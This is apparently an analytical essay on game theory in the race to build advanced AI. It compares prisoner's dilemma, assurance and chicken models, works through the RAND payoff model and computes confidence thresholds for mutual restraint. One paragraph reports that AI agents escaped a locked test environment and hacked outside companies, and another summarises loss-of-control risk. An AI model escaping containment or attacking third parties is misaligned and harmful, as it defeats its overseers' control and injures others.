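# Coordination games in AI development: confidence in cooperation when commitments cannot be verified

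## Why rivals who prefer restraint may still race

A coordination game is a situation in which each participant does best by matching what the others do, and more than one matching outcome is stable, as when drivers all keep to the left or all keep to the right. The competition to build advanced artificial intelligence may also be one. Rival developers might each prefer that all of them go slowly enough to make their systems safe, but each could still go fast because the worst outcome for any of them is to go slowly alone. If so, developers' beliefs about each other are a bigger obstacle to restraint than their preferences.

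In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). They did not ask any company to slow down yet, explaining that no lab could do so alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Two months later, Amodei did call for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk (Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026).

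People in American labs and in Washington fear that slowing AI development at home would give China the lead. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a communication channel, according to Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). They had also been exploring a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, amid accusations of AI theft. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. On this view, a truce among American companies would end before the risks became very small.

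*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes restraint as slowing the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention has time to keep up. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to improve the next one, and it delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Racing means accelerating at the expense of safety work. Pace is a matter of degree, and a developer can be careful in one respect and hasty in another. Treating it as a choice between two options loses that detail, but it shows clearly how one side's choice depends on the other's.

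### Payoffs and equilibria

A game in this sense has players, choices and payoffs. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is for one player, counting everything that player cares about, such as profit, security and the chance of a disaster. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the most famous game, the prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs below. The labels "restrains" and "races" replace the paper's C (cooperate) and D (defect). Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second.

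| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 |
| **A races** | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

If A expects B to show restraint, restraint gives A 1 and racing gives it 1.5. Racing is then A's *best response*, the choice that gives it the most given what B does. If A expects B to race, restraint gives A −0.5 and racing gives it 0, so racing is again the best response. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, meaning that it is A's best choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 0, although each would have got 1 if both had shown restraint.

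Shared racing is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Both players would do better under shared restraint, but it is not an equilibrium because each could raise its payoff from 1 to 1.5 by racing while the other holds back.

### Three games that look alike

This reasoning depends only on the order of the payoffs, and small changes in that order produce different games. Each row of the table ranks the four possible outcomes from one side's point of view. "Race alone" means that this side races while the other restrains, and "restrain alone" means the reverse.

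| Game | Best | Second | Third | Worst | Equilibria | What would solve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both restrain less well than racing alone: race alone | Both restrain | Both race | Restrain alone | Both race | Changed incentives |
| Assurance game | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Both restrain; both race | Confidence |
| Chicken | Race alone | Both restrain | Restrain alone | Both race | One races, the other restrains | A way to settle who yields |

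In the prisoner's dilemma, each side most prefers to race alone, and shared restraint comes second. In the assurance game, shared restraint comes first and racing alone second. Chicken has the same top two outcomes as the prisoner's dilemma, in the same order, but reverses the bottom two, so that both sides racing is worse for each side than holding back while the other races.

More trust does not help players in a prisoner's dilemma, because a player who is certain that the other will hold back still does better by racing. Restraint becomes the better choice only if the payoffs change. With the numbers above, a fine of 0.6 on anyone who races would be enough. Racing would then yield 0.9 instead of 1.5 against a restrained rival and −0.6 against a racing rival, and restraint would yield more in both cases.

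Chicken takes its name from two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping that the other will swerve. Each would rather lose face than crash. A government is playing this game if it thinks an unrestrained race is so dangerous that it would rather fall behind than join in. Confidence that the other side will yield can even do harm here, because it gives a player a strong reason to drive straight on. Dafoe and colleagues point out that if one driver can credibly commit to going straight, the other's best response is to swerve. That avoids the crash, but it rewards whoever commits first to the more aggressive course.

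The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*. A group of hunters can catch a deer only if everyone stays at his post, but one of them leaves to chase a passing hare and the others lose the deer. Rousseau blamed a lack of foresight, while later writers saw a problem of trust. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Skyrms (2001) assigns payoffs to a two-hunter version. Hunting hare yields 3 whatever the other hunter does, hunting stag together yields 4 each, and hunting stag alone yields nothing. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either can expect 2 from the stag and 3 from the hare, so he hunts hare. If both reason this way, each gets 3 instead of 4, even though neither wanted to cheat the other.

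Skyrms allows for a variant in which a lone hare hunter does slightly better than two who compete for the same hares. This variant fits AI more closely, since racing against a restrained rival is presumably better than racing against a fast one. The tension between mutual benefit and individual risk remains as long as the stag is worth more than either hare outcome. Cooperation is harder in larger groups because, when success needs everybody, each participant has to trust all the rest. David Hume remarked that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people hardly can.

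### Which game are AI developers playing?

Axios calls the labs' position a classic prisoner's dilemma because AI may be safer if everyone slows together, while anyone who slows alone risks defeat. That description fits the assurance game just as well. In both games, each developer prefers shared restraint to shared racing and does worst if it holds back alone. The games differ in whether a developer that knew its rivals were holding back would still want to accelerate, and the description leaves this out.

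Researchers disagree about which game describes AI development. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) sets out conditions under which the only equilibrium is for everyone to accelerate, and argues that AI development meets them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats the prisoner's dilemma as central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, and rejects it, partly because racing increases the danger to the racer and partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI systems, matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. The same companies could therefore be in different games for different decisions.

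Much of this dispute depends on how dangerous racing is for the one who races. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research moves ahead at a fixed speed. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. At low risk, racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint from a level start is not. At high risk, their pacing strategy is an equilibrium and constant racing is not. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, a case that a simpler model from the research organisation RAND also captures. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care only about profit; restraint would be easier to sustain if they also cared about losses to the rest of society.

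Some players may not prefer shared restraint. In each round of the experimental race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each player earns 2 if both develop unsafely and 1 if both develop safely, and a player gains more from developing unsafely whatever the other does. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only when unsafe development also risks wiping out a player's winnings. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each over the whole race, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding ruin. These totals are equal when the risk of ruin is about 13 percent. Below that level, both players in this game do better by racing, so assurances about the other's restraint would give them no reason to stop. A developer who believes the risk is that low would first have to be persuaded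 that it is higher.

### Willing, committed, and known to be committed

When both sides prefer shared restraint, their willingness to cooperate is distinct from their commitment to do so and from what each knows about the other's commitment. A developer is willing if it would hold back provided that the others did. Altman's remark, quoted by Axios, that pacing AI is "in everyone's interest" expresses willingness but does not commit OpenAI to anything.

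A committed developer has bound itself to hold back even when racing looks attractive. Anthropic's delay is more than a statement of intent, but the company imposed it on itself and could presumably lift it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei also proposes legislation requiring a wait before a new model can help build its successor. According to Parekh, the wait would be 60 to 90 days. Such a law would come much closer to commitment, at least for the companies it covers.

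Even a firm commitment achieves little if rivals do not know of it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a machine that makes retaliation automatic but delays announcing it, so it deters nobody. Dafoe and colleagues give a gentler example with two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One prefers a particular problem whatever her colleague does. The other is happy with either problem as long as they work together. If he knows her preference, he joins her, and both get the outcome they like best. If he does not, he may guess wrong and choose the other problem, and the collaboration fails even though her commitment was unconditional.

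AI developers have particular trouble making such facts visible. The work happens in software inside companies that guard their secrets, people can copy and modify a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* notes, a training run can take place covertly. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder to sustain the longer a firm can hide new capabilities, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Anthropic has said that a meaningful pause would require each lab to be able to verify that the others had stopped, a condition quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Inspectors and technical checks can meet part of that condition, but a developer deciding whether to hold back still can't be certain that its rivals are doing the same.

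## When both racing and restraint are stable

Whether rivals are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game can depend on how much a country gains by improving its chance of being first, compared with the harm that racing does to everyone. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) presents a model of this comparison that is simple enough to work through by hand.

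### The RAND model

Two countries are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all work of economic or military importance. Exactly one of them will build it first. Each country decides once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to hold back or to race by moving resources from reducing risk to increasing speed.

The country that builds AGI first receives A, which includes new markets, influence over technical standards and military leverage. The other receives B, the benefit of adopting AGI after someone else has built it. If both countries make the same choice, each has a 50 percent chance of being first. If only one country races, the other's chance of being first drops to x, which is below 50 percent. If either races, both lose c, the expected harm from the misuse, loss of control or war that racing makes more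 likely.

Abraham and colleagues don't assign numbers to these quantities. As an example, suppose that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. If both countries show restraint, each can expect half of 100 plus half of 20, which is 60. A country that races alone has a 70 percent chance of 100 and a 30 percent chance of 20, so it can expect 76 before subtracting the harm. The table gives all four outcomes from one country's point of view.

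| Outcome | Expected payoff | With these numbers | If c = 10 | If c = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 0.5A + 0.5B | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Race alone | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 76 − c | 66 | 56 |
| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 − c | 50 | 40 |
| Restrain alone | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 44 − c | 34 | 24 |

If the rival holds back, switching from restraint to racing changes a country's payoff by

(1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

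The first-mover gain, g, is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Here racing raises the chance of being first by 20 percentage points, and first place is worth 80 more than second, so g is 16. Racing against a restrained rival is better than restraint if g is greater than c.

At c = 10, racing is the dominant strategy. A country gets 66 instead of 60 by racing against a restrained rival, and 50 instead of 34 by racing against one that also races. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

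At c = 20, a country that is sure its rival will hold back gets 60 by holding back and 56 by racing, so it holds back. If it expects its rival to race, it gets 40 by racing and 24 by holding back, so it races. Shared restraint and shared racing are therefore both stable, which makes this an assurance game.

Because c is an expected loss, it can be large even when disaster is unlikely. If racing makes a disaster with a loss of 1,000 more likely by 2 percentage points, c is 20. The boundary also depends on the prizes. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, g would fall to 8, and a shared harm of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Racing can't raise a country's chance of being first by more than 50 percentage points, so g can never exceed half the difference between the prizes, which is 40 in the original example.

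The game of Chicken hardly arises in this model. It would require restraint to improve a country's chance of being first and racing to bring a net benefit to both sides. Abraham and colleagues consider both conditions implausible.

### When the race has already started

If its rival races, a country's payoff is 16 higher from racing than from restraint, whatever the value of c. The country suffers the harm either way, so the size of the harm doesn't affect its decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that the harm cancels out in the same way in a different kind of model, where two players choose when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and each player treats the other's acceleration as a given. A catastrophe would hurt both players equally, so fear of it gives neither a reason to wait.

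A worse potential catastrophe even widens what Tan calls the "suicide region", the range of conditions in which players deploy although they expect a loss. The running example also has such a region. If c is 70, each country gets −10 when both race, but a country that holds back alone gets −26, so a country that expects its rival to race will race too.

Tan contrasts this finding with that of Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins. The two results are compatible. With c at 70, a country gets 6 from racing alone and 60 from shared restraint, so neither country would want to break an agreement it trusted. A larger shared harm makes an existing agreement more stable but gives neither side a reason to stop racing first, which matters because AI developers are already racing.

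Tan's two remedies change the payoffs. The first makes whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the damage, and the second shares the winner's prize. In the running example, a penalty of more than 16 on racers alone would make restraint the better choice even against a racing rival. Sharing the prize equally would reduce g to zero.

Tan also predicts that "warning shots" (disasters short of an existential one) will not slow the race, because the prize for winning remains. One recent incident gives some reason to doubt this. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. According to Axios, Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But this accident harmed OpenAI in particular, and under Tan's theory, harm to a developer can deter it.

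### The case for a trust dilemma

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at nearly every cognitive task) would be an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They take their premises from people who want the United States to race. The first is that superintelligence would give the state that builds it a decisive military advantage, strong enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states are rational, understand what is at stake and put their own survival first. Without defending these premises, Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts them should expect three dangers from racing.

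Racing could lead to war. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. A rival that did not understand superintelligence would not see this threat, but it would not be racing either. The racing state could try to hide its project, but even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. The rival might also hold off because it expected to win, but that would require a very close race, which would leave neither side time to spare for safety.

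Another danger is loss of control. A system able to overpower the world's militaries would also threaten the state that built it. To give a decisive advantage, its abilities would probably have to grow very fast, leaving little time to develop ways to control it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but argue that it would be both more likely and more damaging if the military premise is true.

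The remaining danger arises if a country succeeds in building and controlling a superintelligence. The few people in charge of it would have as decisive an advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. They could use that advantage to stage a coup, so a country that raced to defend democracy might lose its own.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer that neither build superintelligence, and that each would refrain if it believed the other would. The second claim requires more than the first, since players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer shared restraint but gain by defecting alone. It holds if states care only about survival, as the second premise says, because a state that is safe while nobody has superintelligence gains no safety by building it and takes on three new risks. But a state that also wants wealth or dominance, or fears that an agreement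 will not last, may see a large gain in racing alone.

Restraint also means different things in the two arguments. In the RAND model, restrained countries still build AGI, and one of them comes second. The worse it is to come second, the larger g becomes and the more tempting it is to race. In Katzke and Futerman's argument, restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so nobody comes second. Under an agreement to go slowly, such as the one Amodei proposes, countries still compete to be first, while a moratorium postpones that competition.

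Even a state in a trust dilemma may race. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States believes it would have a 10 percent chance of losing control if it built superintelligence. It also believes there is a 20 percent chance China will build it if the United States does not, and it considers that outcome just as bad as losing control. The United States therefore builds, but it would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10 percent.

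### Disputes about the prize and the danger

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) shows that experts disagree about how decisive AGI would be and how dangerous it is to hurry. In that collection, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely disarm a well-prepared nuclear opponent. Nobody could test such an attack in advance, and the defender could use decoys, keep critical systems off networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, coming second is less frightening and g is smaller. But a rival would also have less reason to attack, which removes part of the harm that Katzke and Futerman expect from racing. Karl Mueller points out that leaders' beliefs can matter more than the facts, because a state may strike if it wrongly thinks its rival is about to gain such an ability.

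Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because competition leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety as their systems grow more powerful. Sarah Kreps argues that the greater risk is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. A faster and more transparent race might therefore make relations more stable. If racing reduced the total danger in this way, c would be negative and racing would be the dominant strategy.

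Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, first models the rivalry between the United States and China as a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The two countries would have the most economic growth if they cooperated, but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, the option of striking first and "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible. Each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes the existential and systemic risks that build up through misuse, misalignment and proliferation.

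Powerful weapons intensify the conflict in Root's model but are part of Katzke and Futerman's case for restraint. The RAND model suggests that the difference depends on whom the weapon endangers. A weapon that endangers only the loser widens the gap between A and B and so raises g. It favours restraint only if it also endangers the state that builds it, because that danger adds to c. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

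### What makes cooperation easier

Companies face a version of the same choice when they decide how much to spend on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, identifies five factors that make it easier for companies to cooperate. One is trust in the other side, and the rest correspond to the four outcomes in the table. Cooperation is easier when shared restraint is worth more than 60, when a company loses less by holding back alone than it does now, when racing alone is worth less than 56, and when shared racing is worth less than 40.

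Ordinary institutions can change these numbers. Customers who pay more for safe products make restraint more profitable. Fines and lawsuits make racing less profitable, whether a company races alone or alongside others. Drug companies also profit from reaching the market early, and Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason these companies do not abandon safety is that regulators, courts and customers make them bear more of the cost of a dangerous product.

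They also question how much a company gains by being first. A company that arrives later can build on the leader's research, learn what customers want and face clearer regulation. Some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If that were true of AI, B would be close to A or even above it, and companies would have little reason to race. AI development may also have no finish line, although companies would still have reason to hurry if a small lead were valuable.

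Askell and colleagues point out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma also solves a stag hunt, but the reverse is not true. A government that isn't sure which game it faces therefore has reason to change the payoffs as well as to build trust.

### How much harm one racer does

The RAND model assigns the same harm to one racer as to two, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. If the two harms can differ, shared restraint holds if the harm from a single racer is greater than 16. The harm from two racers does not affect this condition, because a country deciding whether to break an agreement compares shared restraint with racing alone. Evidence that an all-out race would be disastrous therefore does not show that an agreement to avoid one would last.

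Suppose that one racer causes a harm of 10 and two cause 30. The payoffs are then 66 for racing alone, 60 for shared restraint, 34 for lone restraint and 30 for shared racing. This is a game of chicken, since a player whose rival races now does better by holding back than by racing too. If one racer causes a harm of 20 and two cause 40, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. Even against a rival who races, the payoff is 24 for holding back and 20 for racing.

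Some of the dangers described above can arise with only one racer. A single superintelligence project could provoke an attack or put too much power in a few hands. Competitive pressure to cut corners requires at least two racers, and a company far ahead of its rivals might face little of it. Askell and colleagues note that a larger lead gives the front-runner less reason to trade safety for speed. A common argument for racing relies on this point, saying that a developer should first build a lead and then use it to work on safety. If the lead reduced the harm from a lone racer from 20 to 10, the payoff from racing alone would again be 66 and the game would again be a prisoner's dilemma.

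A lead may not help this much. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy, the leader stops only after racing to a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle. The follower keeps racing, and the pause ends if the follower catches up. Meanwhile, the leader's existing systems continue to create risk. Katzke and Futerman add that a rival with no hope of catching up has more reason to steal the technology or attack. A lead can provide time, but any estimate of the harm from racing alone has to include the danger of getting and keeping the lead.

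The RAND model may also overstate the harm from a lone racer, because it includes the full harm even if the careful country finishes first. If a disaster can happen only when a racer wins, and a lone racer wins 70 percent of the time, the expected harm from racing alone is 14 when c is 20. Racing alone then has a payoff of 62, which is more than the 60 from restraint, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Restraint would be stable only if c were at least 23. If c were above about 53, restraint would be the better choice even against a racer, because it would preserve a 30 percent chance that the careful country finishes first.

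In all these versions, c is only the harm that racing adds, so it can be small even for a developer who thinks AI is very dangerous, if that developer also thinks going slowly would barely help. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, assume that racing to superintelligence carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. If a catastrophe costs 200 in the units of the running example, c is 30, well above 16. If careful development still carried a 10 percent risk, racing would add only 5 percentage points, c would be 10 and racing would be dominant.

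For restraint to be stable, each developer must also expect to bear enough of the harm itself. Loss of control over a superintelligence would presumably harm everyone, but other harms from AI fall mainly on outsiders. Askell and colleagues give the examples of workers who lose their jobs to automation and defendants who are treated unfairly because of a biased risk assessment. They add that a company may give too little weight to very large disasters, because it cannot pay more in damages than it has. Such a company may be in a prisoner's dilemma with its competitors even though society would lose from the race.

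Which game developers are playing therefore depends on the decision they face. Releasing an ordinary product early brings an immediate gain, and much of the harm falls on others, so the prisoner's dilemma is the natural description. When a step could lead to uncontrollable AI, a developer that believes in the danger and thinks more time would reduce it has good reason to prefer shared restraint to racing alone. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If they meant it and think more time would help, their companies are probably in an assurance game at that step.

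### When the two sides differ

In the basic RAND model, both countries have the same beliefs and the same stakes. Suppose instead that country 1 puts the shared harm at 20, country 2 puts it at 10, and each knows the other's estimate. The table shows each country's payoffs by its own estimate, with country 1's listed first.

| | Country 2 restrains | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 restrains** | 60, 60 | 24, 66 |
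| **Country 1 races** | 56, 34 | 40, 50 |

Racing is dominant for country 2. Country 1 would join in shared restraint, but it knows that country 2 will race, so it races too. The only equilibrium is shared racing, which both countries consider worse than shared restraint. One country that is sceptical of the danger is enough to produce this outcome, and country 1 can't prevent it by proving its own good faith. It has to persuade country 2 that the danger is greater or make racing less attractive to country 2.

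Unequal stakes have the same effect. When c is 20, shared restraint is stable only if neither country values first place over second by more than 100. If the difference were 130 for one country, its first-mover gain would be 26, which exceeds c, so it would race.

Rivals may also start from different positions. In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state leads and the other lags, and each chooses whether to race to superintelligence or pause. The authors measure the cost of a catastrophe, C, in multiples of the value of winning safely. A state returns its rival's pause only if C is above a threshold, and that threshold rises with the rival's chance of winning when both make the same choice. In the version where the winner takes everything and capabilities largely decide who wins, their formulas give these thresholds:

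| Leader's chance of winning | Leader returns a pause if C exceeds | Laggard returns a pause if C exceeds | Leader pauses even against a racer if C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 70% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| 90% | 0 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

When two competitors are equally matched, any cost C from 1.6 to 8.9 times the value of a safe win produces an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call "Trust". When the leader has a 70 percent chance of winning, the range shrinks to between 2.6 and 4.9. At 90 percent it disappears. If C is between 1.0 and 3.7 at those odds, the leader pauses on its own because it will probably win anyway and fears a catastrophe. The laggard races because the leader's caution gives it a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion".

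Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder. These thresholds imply the same for the leader, which becomes more willing to pause as its lead grows. But the laggard becomes less willing, and shared restraint requires both. If the United States is ahead of China, for example, both would have to be alarmed about superintelligence, and China more so.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public have become more worried since 2023, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence includes polls, open letters, the first international AI safety summit and President Biden's executive order on AI. It shows that concern spread, but governments can also become less concerned, and President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Most of the evidence also comes from the United States and its allies, so it is of little help in judging how the Chinese government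 sees the danger.

The leader could instead make losing less bad. If the loser were sure of getting 30 percent of the value of a safe win, a laggard facing a leader with a 70 percent chance of winning would match the leader's pause once C exceeded 1.5, rather than 2.6.

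## How much confidence restraint requires

In an assurance game, a country that is certain its rival will hold back will hold back too. But it has to decide before it knows what the rival will do, so either choice can turn out to be a mistake. The payoffs determine how confident the country must be before restraint is the better choice.

### The confidence threshold

When c is 20 in the running example, a country that restrains itself alone gets 24, which is 16 less than the 40 it would get by joining the race. A country that leaves shared restraint gets 56, which is 4 less than the 60 it would get by staying.

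Suppose the country thinks its rival will hold back with probability p. Restraint is then the better choice if

p × (loss from leaving shared restraint) > (1 − p) × (loss from lone restraint).

Solving for p gives the confidence threshold, p*, which p must exceed:

p* = loss from lone restraint ÷ (loss from lone restraint + loss from leaving shared restraint).

With these numbers, p* is 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 0.8. A country that is 90 percent confident that its rival will hold back expects a payoff of 56.4 from restraint and 54.4 from racing, so it holds back. At 70 percent confidence, it expects 49.2 from restraint and 51.2 from racing, so it races. Two countries can therefore end up racing even though both prefer shared restraint and each thinks the other will probably hold back.

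Abraham and colleagues do not calculate a threshold, but their payoffs imply a simple one. The loss from lone restraint is always g, the first-mover gain, and the loss from leaving shared restraint is c − g. Together they add up to c, so

p* = g ÷ c.

Racing raises a country's expected prize by g whatever its rival does. It adds to the harm only if the rival holds back, because otherwise the harm occurs anyway. The expected harm that racing adds is therefore p × c, and restraint is better when this is greater than g.

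| Shared harm c | Both restrain | Race alone | Both race | Restrain alone | Threshold p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 60 | 59 | 43 | 27 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 60 | 56 | 40 | 24 | 0.80 |
| 32 | 60 | 44 | 28 | 12 | 0.50 |
| 40 | 60 | 36 | 20 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 80 | 60 | −4 | −20 | −36 | 0.20 |

As c falls towards 16, the boundary with the prisoner's dilemma, the threshold rises towards 1, so when c is just above 16, a country still needs to be almost certain that its rival will show restraint. Showing that AI developers are in an assurance game therefore gives only modest reason for optimism unless the harm is well above the first-mover gain.

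Doubling c or halving g halves the threshold. If second place were worth 60 instead of 20, g would be 8, and a harm of 20 would give a threshold of 0.4. A credible promise to share the benefits of AGI with the loser could therefore lower the threshold as much as a belief that racing is twice as dangerous.

The threshold also falls if two racers do more harm than one, because a party that wrongly trusts its rival to hold back then loses less by not racing. Suppose one racer causes a harm of 20 and two cause 30. Shared racing then yields 30 instead of 40, so lone restraint is only 6 worse than joining the race, and the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6.

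A threshold of 0.8 allows for 20 percent doubt from all sources combined. Suppose a country sees a 10 percent chance that its rival puts the harm below 16, in which case the rival will race regardless. That leaves 10 percent for the chance that the rival prefers shared restraint but races out of distrust, or that its government orders restraint and a company or agency disobeys.

### The better outcome and the better bet

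Shared restraint and shared racing can both be stable. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), the game theorists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed two criteria for which equilibrium rational players should expect. An equilibrium is *payoff dominant* if it is better for every player than any other equilibrium. Shared restraint is payoff dominant in the running example because it yields 60, while shared racing yields 60 − c.

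The other criterion, *risk dominance*, concerns how safe a choice is for a player who does not know what the other will do. In a symmetric game with two choices, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where both players make the choice with the higher expected payoff if the other player is equally likely to do either. At c = 20, a country that thinks the other is equally likely to race or show restraint gets 42 on average from restraint and 48 from racing, so shared racing is risk dominant. At c = 40, it gets 32 from restraint and 28 from racing, so shared restraint is risk dominant.

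Restraint is risk dominant when p* is below one half, which requires c to be more than twice g. In the running example, c must exceed 32. When c is between 16 and 32, shared restraint is the better equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one. The same is true of hunting stag in Skyrms's stag hunt, where the threshold is 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 0.75.

The case for payoff dominance is that nobody has a reason to want the worse equilibrium. If everyone can see that shared restraint is best for all, each can expect the others to choose it. Crawford (1991) points out in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* that this reasoning takes no deep knowledge of game theory. Harsanyi and Selten originally gave payoff dominance priority over risk dominance when the two conflicted.

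But a player who relies on this argument has to believe that the others find it convincing, and that they expect everyone else to find it convincing too. Payoff dominance also doesn't account for how much a player loses by being wrong. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compares two stag hunts in which two stag hunters get 1 each, two hare hunters get 0 each, and a player who hunts hare while the other hunts stag loses 1. A lone stag hunter loses 1 in the first game and 100 in the second. Hunting stag is the payoff-dominant choice in both games, although the confidence threshold is one third in the first and 98 percent in the second.

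One argument for risk dominance comes from models of large populations in which people usually choose what has worked best against recent behaviour but occasionally make mistakes. If p* is 0.8, a population that normally holds back will switch to racing once more than a fifth of its members race by mistake, while a racing population will switch back only if more than four fifths hold back by mistake. If mistakes are rare, the population will therefore spend almost all of its time racing. This result depends on how people learn, and in some models where people copy whoever is most successful, the population can settle on the better equilibrium.

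In 1995 Harsanyi changed his mind and adopted risk dominance as the criterion. But even odds are only a starting point for a player who knows nothing about the other, and AI developers know a good deal about each other. A developer with good evidence that its rival is 90 percent likely to hold back should use that estimate. If the threshold for restraint is 80 percent confidence, restraint is then rational even though racing is risk dominant. Global games, which are models where players have slightly different information about the payoffs, provide a stronger argument for risk dominance.

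When the two sides differ, Harsanyi and Selten compare the products of the players' losses from leaving each equilibrium. With the payoffs in the running example, restraint is risk dominant by this test if the two countries' thresholds add up to less than 1. Suppose one country puts the harm at 20 and the other at 100, and each knows the other's estimate. Their thresholds are 0.8 and 0.16, which add up to 0.96, so restraint is only just risk dominant. The less worried country still needs to be 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back, but it has good reason to be, since the rival needs to be only 16 percent confident to do the same.

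### More than two developers

Several companies and at least two countries are developing advanced AI. Suppose six developers face the same incentives as the two countries at c = 20, and a single racer is enough to cause the full harm and put everyone who holds back at a disadvantage. Each developer then has to be 80 percent confident that all five others will hold back.

If five other developers decide independently and each is 80 percent likely to hold back, the probability that all five do so is only 33 percent (0.8 to the fifth power). For that probability to reach 80 percent, each must be about 96 percent likely to hold back. The table shows how the required reliability rises with the number of developers.

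| Developers | Reliability each must have if p* = 0.8 | Reliability each must have if p* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 11 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

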